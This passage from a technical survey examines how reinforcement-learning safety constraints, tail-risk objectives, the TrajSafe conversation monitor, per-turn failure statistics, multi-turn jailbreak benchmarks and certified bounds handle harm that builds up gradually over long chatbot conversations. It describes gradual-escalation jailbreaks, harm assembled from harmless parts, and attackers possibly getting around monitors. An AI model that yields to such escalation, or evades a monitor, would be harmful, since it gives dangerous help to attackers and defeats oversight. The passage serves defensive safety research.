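The limit also gets harder to meet as conversations get longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a guarantee that each turn is safe with probability at least 0.95. Multiplying across turns lowers the guaranteed probability to 0.60 over 10 turns, 0.36 over 20 and 0.08 over 50, so a target of 0.9 can be guaranteed for only two turns. (The formal guarantee covers small edits to the input, such as changed characters, not gradual escalation.) A model trained under such a limit could therefore lower its risk of a violation by ending conversations early.

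### The worst turn

To take severity into account, a designer can limit the cost of the worst turn:

$$M = \max_{1 \le t \le T} c_t$$

The worst turn has a cost of 12 if the assistant goes along and 0 if it asks, so the assistant learns to ask under any strict limit below 12. Training can work as it does with the flag. The state carries the highest cost so far, and each turn adds only the amount, if any, by which its cost exceeds that maximum.

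Another way is to train a critic for the maximum instead of the sum. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use one in a study of simulated robots. Its training target is the larger of the current violation and the discounted prediction for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow \max\big(c_t,\; \gamma\, V(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Discounting still shrinks this value, though long conversations don't dilute it. At γ = 0.9, the 12-point harm at turn 10 counts as 5.17 at turn 2, so a limit of 6 would allow the model to go along.

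The worst turn is a poor measure when harm builds up gradually:

| Conversation | Any violation | Worst turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points of harm at turn 10 | yes | 12 | 12 |
| 1 point of harm at each of ten turns | yes | 1 | 10 |
| An essay assembled from parts that each cost nothing | no | 0 | 0 |

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this failure *conversational risk accumulation* and proposes scoring the state of the conversation as it develops. Without such a score, none of the three measures in the table flags the essay.

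### A limit at every turn

A limit can also apply separately to each turn. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,c_t \mid s_t\,] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t$$

and contrast it with a limit on the total. The total suits quantities like energy use, while a limit at every step suits accidents.

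An algorithm that applies this limit only to the immediate cost fails in the running example. At turn 2, both replies have zero cost, so both are allowed. At turn 10, the assistant that went along has no allowed reply, because nothing it writes can prevent the harm. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider this the biggest difficulty with such limits. They assume that the agent can make an emergency stop, and they penalise the action that led to the dead end. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be handing the conversation to a person. In the example, the penalty would apply to the turn-9 reply, and the ordinary return would still have to propagate it back to turn 2.

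*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) solves this by working backwards. It starts from the unsafe states and marks a state as *potentially unsafe* if every available action might lead to a marked state at the next step. In the running example, if the model goes along at turn 2, the state at turn 10 is unsafe. Every reply at turn 9 leads there, so turn 9 is marked too, and so on back to turn 3. Turn 2 stays unmarked because asking avoids the marked states, so asking is the only safe action there. The method therefore restricts the early reply to prevent the late harm, without any discounting.

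They also change how violations add up. With a threshold of $\tau$, the total violation is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(c_t - \tau,\; 0)$$

so a step below the threshold earns no credit. Take the earlier case of 23 harmless turns followed by a 12-point harm, with a limit of 0.5. The signed tally came to zero, but this sum is 11.5.

The backward method needs to know which states can follow each reply, and in a conversation almost any state can. If every state has some tiny chance of leading to harm, the method marks all of them, including the first, and no policy qualifies. Formal guarantees in robotics also rely on conditions that conversations don't meet. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) guarantees safety at every step from every permitted start, but it assumes known equations of motion, and there are no known equations for what a user will write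 next. Its tests also covered systems with at most ten state dimensions.

### A budget that runs down

A designer who wants to limit the total in every single conversation can give the assistant a safety budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. It starts at the limit $d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

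where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. While the budget is not negative, the agent earns its normal reward. Once it falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the reward at each step.

This turns a limit on the total into a check at every turn. Because costs are never negative, a conversation that exceeds its limit can't get back under it, so the final total stays within the limit only if every running total does. With an infinite penalty, the limit holds with probability one instead of on average, so safe conversations can't offset harmful ones. The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input, so it can become more careful as the budget shrinks. If training starts from random budgets, one policy can learn to handle a range of limits.

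In the running example with a budget of 5 and no discount on cost, the balance stays at 5 until turn 10, when the harm takes it to −7. If the penalty exceeds the 8 points the assistant would earn by going along, it learns to ask instead. The penalty has to apply to the closing balance, since a harm on the last turn leaves no later turn in which to apply it.

A discount can enter this design through the budget or through the reward. Dividing the budget by $\gamma_c$ each turn makes any unused part grow. At $\gamma_c = 0.9$, a budget of 5 at turn 1 becomes 12.9 by turn 10, which is enough to allow the 12-point harm. The reward includes the penalty and has its own discount. In practice the penalty has to be finite, and if the reward discount is 0.9, the penalty must be above 13.2 to deter the harm at turn 10 and above 1,562 to deter one at turn 50. These are the same break-even values as for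 a cost subtracted from reward.

Sootla and colleagues ensure safety only for the finished policy, not during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds can reduce violations along the way. Yu and colleagues also point to work on costs that must stay within their limit at every step with certainty, which produced both algorithms and proofs of computational hardness. A further drawback for chatbots is that a budget allows the assistant to do harm until the budget runs out. With 3 points left, the objective doesn't discourage a harm of 2.

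### Different discounts for reward and cost

A designer could avoid shrinking late harms by discounting only the reward. Sootla and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues both allow separate discount factors for reward and cost. With a factor of 0.9 for reward and 1 for cost, the assistant in the running example compares discounted rewards of 5.70 with a harm of 12, and learns to ask. The discounted rewards from going along can never total more than 10, so a harm of 10 or more deters the assistant however late the harm comes.

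The drawback is that plans can become inconsistent over time. Suppose that at turn 10 the assistant could give a reply that earns 10 points and does 8 points of harm. Viewed from turn 2, the reward is worth only 4.3 and the harm still counts as 8, so the best plan is to refuse. At turn 10 the reward is worth the full 10, so the assistant complies despite having planned to refuse.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with procrastination. Every day, an agent chooses between play, which is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The possible plans are worth:

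| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice and again prefers to play first. So it always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. If objectives can have different discount factors, no combined objective that depends only on the current state and action can satisfy a set of mild conditions on rational choice, including that today's plan for tomorrow matches tomorrow's preference. Extending the state with one extra number per objective avoids this problem. In the turn-10 case, the state could record how much weight reward has lost since the start of the conversation. The 10 points would then still count as 3.9 at turn 10, and the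 assistant would refuse, as planned. The drawback is that helpfulness counts for less and less as a conversation continues, even when it is harmless. If the conversation has a natural end, setting both discount factors to 1 is simpler.

### Why a zero limit makes the discount irrelevant in principle

There is one limit for which the discount on cost doesn't matter. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, want a policy that never violates, and they express this as a limit of zero on discounted cost. For costs that can't be negative and any γ above 0,

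$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} c_t\Big] = 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad P_\pi\big(c_t > 0 \text{ for some } t\big) = 0$$

A sum of non-negative costs with positive weights is zero only if every cost is zero. In the running example, the harm adds 4.6 points to the discounted cost from turn 1 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.02 at γ = 0.5. Both are above zero, so a limit of zero rules out going along in either case. Standard methods for discounted limits can therefore, in principle, enforce a rule against any violation.

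In practice, an algorithm has to estimate the discounted cost, and it can't tell a tiny value from zero. Zhang and colleagues show how small the values get. Their method limits the expected discounted cost from every state onward. To rule out a violation of size ε up to $N$ steps ahead, this limit can be no higher than

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\gamma^{N}$$

because a violation $N$ steps away adds only that much. For a violation of size 1 at γ = 0.9, this is 0.12 at 20 turns and 0.005 at 50. A critic whose predictions are typically off by 0.01 can't detect the second one. If the violation also happens in only one conversation in a thousand, its expected discounted cost is about five millionths. And a batch of 1,000 rollouts would contain no example of it 37% of the time.

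A zero limit is also a problem for methods that adjust a penalty weight on cost. They normally lower the weight once the cost is below the limit, but cost can't fall below zero, so the weight can only rise. According to Wagner and colleagues, the result then depends heavily on the starting weight, because a small one can permit unsafe behavior and a large one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

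Their own method requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available in a small step, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. The share is 75% in the main experiments. They prove that an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost in problems with finitely many states.

Wagner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots against ten others, all with the limit set to zero. With their method, 98% to 100% of episodes had no violations on three easier tasks, but only 66% to 79% had none on four harder ones. Some of the other methods were safer on the harder tasks but mostly earned negative reward. No method came close to perfect safety on those tasks, which the researchers attribute partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

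Relaxing the limit wasn't a good solution either. With a limit of 15, the rival methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, their reward rose modestly, but they became clearly less safe.

A language model probably can't reach exactly zero probability of a violation, since it gives at least a tiny probability to almost any reply. The zero limit is more useful for guiding training than as a property to certify.

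### Safe on average, unsafe in the tail

If some harm is unavoidable, it matters how that harm is spread across conversations. We can read an example from Tetteh and Fleming as 100 conversations, of which ninety have no cost and ten have a cost of 100 each. The average cost is 10, so the policy stays within an average limit of 25, even though one conversation in ten has a cost four times that limit.

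*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures what this average hides. It is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of conversations:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of a conversation, and $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of conversations don't exceed. For 100 conversations and $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR is the average cost of the ten highest-cost conversations, which is 100 in the example. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the average cost of all conversations.

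The running example needs adjusting here because its harm is certain. If every conversation in which the assistant goes along has a cost of 12, the worst tenth also averages 12. If instead one in ten has a cost of 120 and the others have none, the average is still 12, but the worst tenth averages 120. An average-cost limit of 25 then lets the assistant go along every time. A CVaR limit of 25 on the worst tenth lets it go along in only about a fifth of conversations, because at most about 2% of all conversations can be harmful.

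CVaR depends on the choice of $\alpha$. If one conversation in a hundred costs 1,200 and the rest cost nothing, CVaR is 120 with $\alpha = 0.1$, because the worst tenth includes nine harmless conversations for every harmful one. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it is the full 1,200. When costs can't be negative, CVaR is at most the average cost divided by $\alpha$. A limit of 2.5 on average cost would therefore guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 for the worst tenth, though a looser limit might be enough.

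CVaR also depends on who uses the system. If the number of harmless conversations in the example doubles to 180, the ten harmful ones make up about 5% of the total, and the average of the worst tenth falls from 100 to about 53. The ordinary average falls by the same proportion, so a safety team should measure either average on a fixed mix of users.

### When training can control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming measured the cost of the worst tenth of episodes for five standard algorithms that limit average cost. On three tasks in which a robot navigates around hazards, the worst tenth averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average. Constrained policy optimization met the limit on one task, with an average cost of 19 against a limit of 25, but its worst tenth still averaged 139. Its reward was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods.

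They then tried four stricter approaches on these navigation tasks:

- a critic for the worst violation ahead, which blocks reward-seeking in states it considers unsafe
- a remaining budget in the state, as in Sauté RL
- a penalty weight that responds to the worst recent episodes instead of the average
- a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future cost, so that the penalty can target its upper end

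All four failed in the same way. As the penalty rose, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often got worse. Raising the penalty can therefore make an agent useless without making it safe.

The results were much better for simulated robots that had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own method combines a critic for the cost distribution with more optimistic exploration. It kept the worst tenth within the limit in every training run on three of four tasks, and in four of five runs on the last. Simpler versions of the method also worked on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried them, and so did ordinary algorithms with a lower limit on average cost, so the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to be the main factor.

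Their explanation is that a policy can control the tail if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In two of the running tasks, 100% and 99.5% of episodes were safe, and they typically earned a high reward. In one navigation task, some episodes were safe and rewarding, but only 7% of all episodes were safe. This is an association that is hard to separate from the type of task, because all the successes were in running tasks and all the failures were in navigation tasks.

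They also varied the number of hazards in one navigation task. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed about the same, but the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, the worst tenth reached 397 and the reward collapsed. Each setting had only one training run, the result for two hazards didn't fit the trend, and none of the settings was safe.

If the explanation also holds for chatbots, limits on the worst conversations should work best where the assistant has a safe reply that is still useful. Asking the user what an ambiguous project is for may be one. A stricter limit may mostly produce refusals where refusing is the only safe option.

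### Tail objectives in language-model training

Safe RLHF, a common way to train language models with a separate safety constraint, limits the expected cost of a response. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that this guarantees nothing about rare, severe outputs. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, make the same objection. Their method scores a batch of outputs and updates the model only on the lowest-scoring share, with larger changes for worse scores.

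On its own, this update can only make bad outputs less likely, not directly reinforce good ones. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore began with full batches and gradually narrowed them to the worst outputs, so that the model also learned to respond well to difficult prompts. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models, to continue negative film reviews positively and toxic comments without toxicity. In their illustrations with GPT-2, the method scored higher than standard training, particularly on the most negative and toxic prompts.

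Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that can adjust its caution after training. They use an equivalent formula for CVaR, which in terms of cost is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\, \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \eta,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

The number $\eta$ is a threshold for the tail, and only costs above it add to the second term. In the example with 90 conversations at zero and ten at 100, setting $\eta = 0$ gives 0 + 10 × 10 = 100, and setting $\eta = 100$ gives 100 + 0 = 100. This helps in training because a small network can learn $\eta$ alongside the policy, which removes the need for sorting.

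The model receives the risk level $\alpha$ as an input, and training covers a range of levels. A medical service could then choose a small $\alpha$ and a creative-writing tool a large one, without training separate models. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as models each trained for a single risk level. Building $\alpha$ into the model's parameters controlled its behavior more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

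Chaudhary and colleagues define the tail by ranking outputs across the whole batch, so it consists largely of responses to the most provocative prompts. Liu and colleagues define it as the worst responses to each prompt. For gradual jailbreaks, ranking across conversations is probably better because it concentrates training on conversations in which users are attacking the model.

Chittepu and colleagues go further and constrain the whole distribution of costs. They sort the costs of the new model and a reference model from lowest to highest, compare them rank by rank, and require the new model's to be lower by enough in total. Giving more weight to the highest costs turns this into a constraint on the tail, with CVaR as a special case. In their tests, the approach produced more harmless responses than Safe RLHF at similar helpfulness. However, the constraint counts only the ranks where the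 new model's cost is lower, so with equal weights a model could meet it through large improvements in ordinary cases while its worst cases got worse.

All tail methods need examples of the tail. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that standard reinforcement learning samples from the model itself, which may rarely produce its worst outputs. Its solution is to learn a second sampler that produces bad outputs more often. In conversations, a simulated attacker can similarly elicit bad outputs more often.

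The three methods that optimise or constrain the tail score single responses. Applying them to conversations would mean using the undiscounted cost of the whole conversation as $C$. A discounted cost would understate disasters that happen late in a conversation, so those conversations might not be counted in the worst tenth.

### TrajSafe: a monitor trained on whole conversations

The most complete conversational example is TrajSafe, which Guo and colleagues developed alongside their HarmAmp benchmark. A separate, smaller model with 3 billion parameters monitors the conversation and can add an instruction to the assistant's context before each reply, without retraining the assistant. By default, the monitor passes, adding nothing. Otherwise, it can tell the assistant to ask about the user's intent, limit what the answer contains, steer towards a safer goal, or refuse. Asking about intent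 is the option that prevents the harm in the running example.

Training begins with examples of each kind of intervention and continues with reinforcement learning on simulated conversations. Some simulated users have a malicious goal and others a harmless one. The training algorithm knows which is which, but the monitor has to infer it from the messages. The reward for a finished conversation is

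$$R = (1-w)(1-h) + w\,s$$

where $h$ is a harm score from 0 to 1 for the whole conversation, $s$ measures how well the monitor chose when to intervene, and the weight $w$ is 0.5. If $n$ is the number of turns with an intervention and $T$ the total number of turns, then

$$s_{\text{harmless}} = \begin{cases} 1 & n = 0 \\ 0.3\,\dfrac{T-n}{T} & n > 0 \end{cases} \qquad s_{\text{malicious}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n = 0 \\ 1 & n = 1 \text{ or } 2 \\ \max\big(0,\; 1 - 0.3\,(n-2)\big) & n > 2 \end{cases}$$

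The monitor thus has a budget of two interventions against a malicious user, and each further one costs 0.15 of the total reward until $s$ reaches zero. For a ten-turn conversation, the rewards are:

| User's goal | Interventions | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2 | safe ($h = 0$) | 1.00 |
| Malicious | 5 | safe | 0.55 |
| Malicious | 0 | safe | 0.50 |
| Malicious | 2 | harmful ($h = 1$) | 0.50 |
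| Malicious | 0 | harmful | 0.00 |
| Harmless | 0 | safe | 1.00 |
| Harmless | 1 | safe | 0.64 |

There is no discount, so a harm at turn 10 counts in full when judging a missed chance to intervene at turn 2. Because $h$ covers the whole conversation, it can also include harm that arises from individually acceptable parts, if the classifier that assigns the score detects it.

In the running example, the monitor has to decide at turn 2 whether the assistant should ask what the project is for. Asking raises the reward from 0 to 1 if the user is malicious and lowers it from 1 to 0.64 if not, so it raises the expected reward when the chance of a malicious user is above about 27%. This threshold comes from the raw rewards, and the training algorithm may shift it because the algorithm compares conversations with the same goal. But it shows how the formula penalizes an unnecessary question. Oddly,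 two useless interventions in a harmful conversation earn the same reward as no interventions in a conversation that stays safe anyway. This encourages the monitor to step in even when the assistant would have refused by itself.

At each turn in training, the monitor samples several possible interventions, and the assistant and simulated user continue from each one, so the conversations form a tree. The algorithm can then compare interventions at the same point by what happened later, much as MTSA compares two replies by what follows them. The conversations also share their early turns, which leaves fewer turns to generate. With two options at each of three turns, a tree needs 14 turns to produce eight conversations, compared with 24 if each starts from scratch.

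The table gives the results, in per cent, on the 132 malicious and 146 harmless test scenarios. As in the earlier HarmAmp comparison, the harm score measures whether any violation occurred. Over-refusal is the share of harmless conversations with an unnecessary refusal.

| Assistant | Harm score alone | With TrajSafe | Over-refusal alone | With TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.36 | 9.85 | 8.90 | 11.64 |
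| Qwen3-4B | 42.42 | 0.76 | 21.23 | 21.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.39 | 0.76 | 12.33 | 15.07 |

A score of 0.76% corresponds to a single harmful conversation. On all three assistants, existing safety classifiers left more harm and caused more unnecessary refusals than TrajSafe. These tests scored harm with a different classifier from the one used in training, so TrajSafe didn't just learn to do well on its training classifier.

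With Llama, the trained monitor intervened on 40% of turns in malicious conversations and 5% in harmless ones. An untrained monitor that relied only on a prompt intervened on 80% of turns in malicious conversations and 94% in harmless ones, and still left a harm score of 54.55%. Training apparently taught the monitor when to intervene.

The ablation suggests which parts of the training mattered:

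| Monitor | Llama-3.1-8B harm score | GPT-5-mini harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples only | 40.91 | 5.30 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, without the tree | 20.45 | 3.03 |
| Plus the tree (full TrajSafe) | 9.85 | 0.76 |

On Llama, reinforcement learning cut the number of harmful conversations from 54 to 27, and the tree cut it to 13. The GPT-5-mini counts follow the same pattern but are only seven, four and one. Guo and colleagues didn't test a version that scores each turn separately, or one without the intervention budget, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from judging the whole conversation.

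On scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark not used in its training, TrajSafe also reduced harm from 73.08% to 15.38% with Llama and from 38.46% to 7.69% with Qwen3-4B. It added 34% to the time per turn and hardly changed the assistants' general abilities. Qwen3-4B with safety training applied directly to its weights scored 63.1% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary model with TrajSafe.

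The objective still averages over conversations, so it doesn't give extra weight to the worst ones. Because the harm score $h$ can't exceed 1, a catastrophe counts no more than any other clearly harmful conversation. A designer could use an uncapped score instead and train on the worst tenth of conversations, but nobody appears to have tried this with a monitor of this kind. The tests used simulated users who followed written plans within a single session. Guo and colleagues warn that real attackers may find ways around the monitor once they know how it works.

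## Measuring safety turn by turn and finding the cause of a late failure

The harm score used to test TrajSafe counts the conversations that contain a violation but doesn't show which turn it happened in. To judge whether training protects late turns, an evaluator needs a failure rate for each turn. A high rate at turn 10 can have several causes, and a different discount factor would fix only one of them, so the evaluator also needs tests that distinguish the causes.

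### The failure rate at each turn

Let $p_t$ be the probability that a conversation fails at turn $t$, given that it was safe until then. "Fails" means that a judge who has read the conversation so far finds it harmful for the first time. The share of conversations that are safe through turn $T$ is then

$$S_T = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_T)$$

If $p_t$ is the same at every turn, this gives the compounding formula for repeated attempts. The turns don't have to be independent, because each $p_t$ already takes the earlier turns into account. In the *TRACE* paper, Li and colleagues show that when $p_t$ varies, using its lowest value for every turn in the compounding formula still gives a lower bound on the risk.

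To estimate $p_t$, divide the number of first failures at turn $t$ by the number of conversations that reached turn $t$ safely. Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 conversations with simulated users who leave at different times:

| Turn | Reached safely | First failures | Failure rate | Share safe so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 8 | 1% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 600 | 6 | 1% | 97.0% |
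| 4 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 91.3% |
| 6 | 100 | 6 | 6% | 85.8% |

Only 46 conversations failed, so 95.4% stayed safe, but most ended before the risk rose. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance that a six-turn conversation stays safe is 85.8%. This assumes that users who left would have faced the same risk as those who stayed. If attackers tend to give up after a firm refusal, the estimate is too low.

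*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this estimator to models that handle images as well as text. Training raised the share of dialogues that were safe through turn 8 from 6.0% to 67.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 12.9% to 71.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The judge scores replies from −3 to 3, and the paper counts any score below 2 as a failure, which is odd because the judge's instructions give a bare refusal a 0 or a 1. When only scores below 0 count as failures, so that only harmful replies are included, the share safe through turn 10 rose from 9% to 80%, so the improvement doesn't depend on counting bare refusals as failures.

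Their main safety measure is less suited to long conversations. A dialogue passes if its average safety score is at least 2.8. That is strict for their dialogues, which have at most ten turns, but a 30-turn dialogue would pass with one reply at −3 and 29 perfect replies.

The share of safe replies at a given turn is easy to confuse with the share of conversations that have been safe up to that turn. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the share of safe replies, including replies that came after an earlier failure. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of 51st replies. (They call the 51st reply depth 101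 because they count both sides' messages.) A conversation with no failures has a safe reply at every turn, so at most 15% to 44% of conversations can have stayed safe through the 51st reply.

A steady decline like this can happen even if the risk per turn isn't rising. For GPT-OSS-20B on the first request, the share of safe replies fell from 90% to 46% by the sixth reply and to 28% by the 51st. If no conversation ever recovered from a failure, this would imply a failure rate of about 13% per reply at first and only about 1% later. Some conversations probably did recover, so these rates are only illustrative. Failure rates often fall over time simply because the most vulnerable conversations fail first. A rising rate is stronger evidence that the model's refusals are weakening or that the user is escalating, because losing vulnerable conversations early can only lower the rate.

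Studies of other kinds of failure also found that the risk changes over time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models a waiting task in which eating early counted as failure. The failure rate stayed nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini, peaked in the first few simulated minutes for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and peaked both early and late for Llama-3.1-8B. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studied whether models keep their answers consistent under pressure. It found that a simple statistical model could flag most failing conversations several turns before the first inconsistent answer. Neither study measured harm, but both suggest that an average failure rate per turn can hide how the risk changes during a conversation.

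### Few conversations reach the late turns

In the table above, the failure rate at turn 6 comes from only 100 conversations. With six failures, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 13%.

Zero failures would not prove that the risk is zero. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

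$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 100 conversations, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1% at turn 20, an evaluator needs 3,000 conversations that reach turn 20 safely and have no failures there. If a tenth of the remaining users leave after each turn, only 13.5% of conversations reach turn 20, so the evaluator has to start about 22,000.

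An evaluator can reduce the number of turns generated by having simulated users stay until turn 20, or by pooling neighboring turns and estimating their average failure rate. Starting from stored histories also saves turns, but the tested model might never have produced those histories itself. Branching many continuations from one history adds less information than the number of branches suggests, because the branches aren't independent. For example, each of the shorter tests by Salmani and Lewis explored 2,048 paths, all starting from the same request.

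Three hundred complete 20-turn conversations without a failure are enough to show that fewer than 1% of such conversations fail. Estimating failure rates for individual turns takes much more data and is mainly useful for diagnosis. Both kinds of result apply only to users and attacks like those in the test, and a count of zero may also mean that the judge missed failures.

### What current benchmarks measure

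Public benchmarks provide thousands of conversations, but most are short. *SafeDialBench*, by Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025), has 4,053 dialogues of three to ten turns in English and Chinese. Judges score each reply from 1 to 10, and the dialogue gets the lowest of these scores, so safe turns can't offset a harmful one.

Its weakness is that the test is static. People wrote the user's messages while talking to one of three other models, and the tested model receives that history even if its own early replies would have led to a different conversation.

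*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of 10,389 scripted attacks, each two to six turns long. It scores the same replies with two automatic judges and checks both judges against human ratings on a sample.

| Model tested | Attack success, Llama Guard | Attack success, GPT judge | Llama Guard agrees with people | GPT judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 83.3 | 26.6 | 77.2 | 13.4 |
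| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 63.0 | 92.6 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 91.3 |

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of model. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, Llama Guard was closer to the human ratings overall, but it flagged 60% of the answers that people considered harmless. An evaluator should therefore compare the judge's ratings with human ratings separately for each model, and preferably separately for early and late turns.

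Song and colleagues also found that the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-message ones grew with the number of turns. But they built the benchmark by keeping attacks that had already worked on several models, and the attacks of different lengths had different goals, so the success rates don't measure how often real conversations fail or the effect of adding a turn.

The effect of length is also uneven in other tests. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues used failed in 25.6% of two-turn dialogues on the SafeMT benchmark, 41.9% of four-turn ones and 33.5% of eight-turn ones. After training, it failed less often at every length, but its failure rate rose steadily from 6.2% to 20.8% as dialogues got longer.

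### What a certified bound guarantees

Tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, by Liu and colleagues, instead seeks a guarantee against every attacker in a defined class. It bounds the lowest probability, over all those attackers, that a conversation stays safe for $k$ turns. The simplest bound is $p_{\text{safe}}^{\,k}$, where $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the worst-case chance of staying safe for one more turn.

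*Safety persistence* is meant to improve on this. Picture each conversation as a point on a map with an unsafe region, and call its distance from that region the safety margin. A system has safety persistence if, after any turn, there is a probability of at least β that the conversation is still safe and has kept at least a fixed fraction of its margin. The margin then stays above zero and the same condition applies at the next turn, so the conversation stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least

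$$\beta^k \;\ge\; 1 - k(1-\beta)$$

The right-hand side gives an estimate of a safe conversation length. For example, with β = 0.98 and a tolerated risk of 10%, the guarantee covers five turns.

The persistence bound is better than simple multiplication if β is larger than $p_{\text{safe}}$. For LLaMA-2-7B, Liu and colleagues estimate β at 0.79 and $p_{\text{safe}}$ at 0.78, which gives 0.31 instead of 0.29 over five turns. But β is the worst-case probability of staying safe with enough margin, a stricter condition than staying safe, so its true value can't exceed that of $p_{\text{safe}}$. The small gain must come from how the two probabilities were estimated, not from persistence.

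Their other idea, which offers a more convincing gain, is to group similar conversations into clusters and estimate safety separately within each cluster and for moves between clusters. In their example, a 20-turn conversation changes cluster three times. If turns within a cluster are 98% safe and turns that change cluster are 70% safe, the bound is $0.98^{17} \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.24$. Using a worst-case rate of 0.9 for every turn gives only 0.12. The gain shrinks if an attacker can force more cluster changes.

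Even the combined bounds are low. Over five turns, they guarantee 36% safety for LLaMA-2-7B and 55% for GPT-4o. Over 20 turns, the guarantee for LLaMA-2-7B falls to 2%.

The guarantee also covers only small changes to the text. In the main experiments, the attacker can change up to five characters of a reference message at each turn, and the researchers estimate the safety rates by sampling such edits. A gradual jailbreak changes what the user asks for, so covering it would require a guarantee for each turn that holds for all messages with a similar meaning, which the paper leaves to future work.

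Liu and colleagues also ran scripted escalations, and the models stayed safe more often than the bounds required, though this is a test result and not a guarantee. For tests longer than five turns, they added harmless filler before the escalation. LLaMA-2-7B stayed safe in 55% of five-turn conversations and 22% of 20-turn conversations. The long neutral history may have weakened the model's refusals, or the extra harmless replies may have caused more false alarms, because the detector searches for phrases such as "how to make".

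### The same request after different histories

A matched test can separate these explanations by keeping the final request the same and changing only what comes before it. In separate runs, the evaluator presents the request alone, after a long neutral history, and after an equally long history that changes the request's meaning.

In the running example, the request might be to add home addresses to the list of names. The neutral history could be about cooking. In the third version, the user has mentioned wanting to frighten the people on the list. The test should also include openly harmful requests, preceded in the third version by a history that makes them seem more ordinary. A good model would respond as follows:

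| Final request | Alone | After a neutral history | After a history that changes its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | help or ask | help or ask | refuse |
| Openly harmful | refuse | refuse | refuse |

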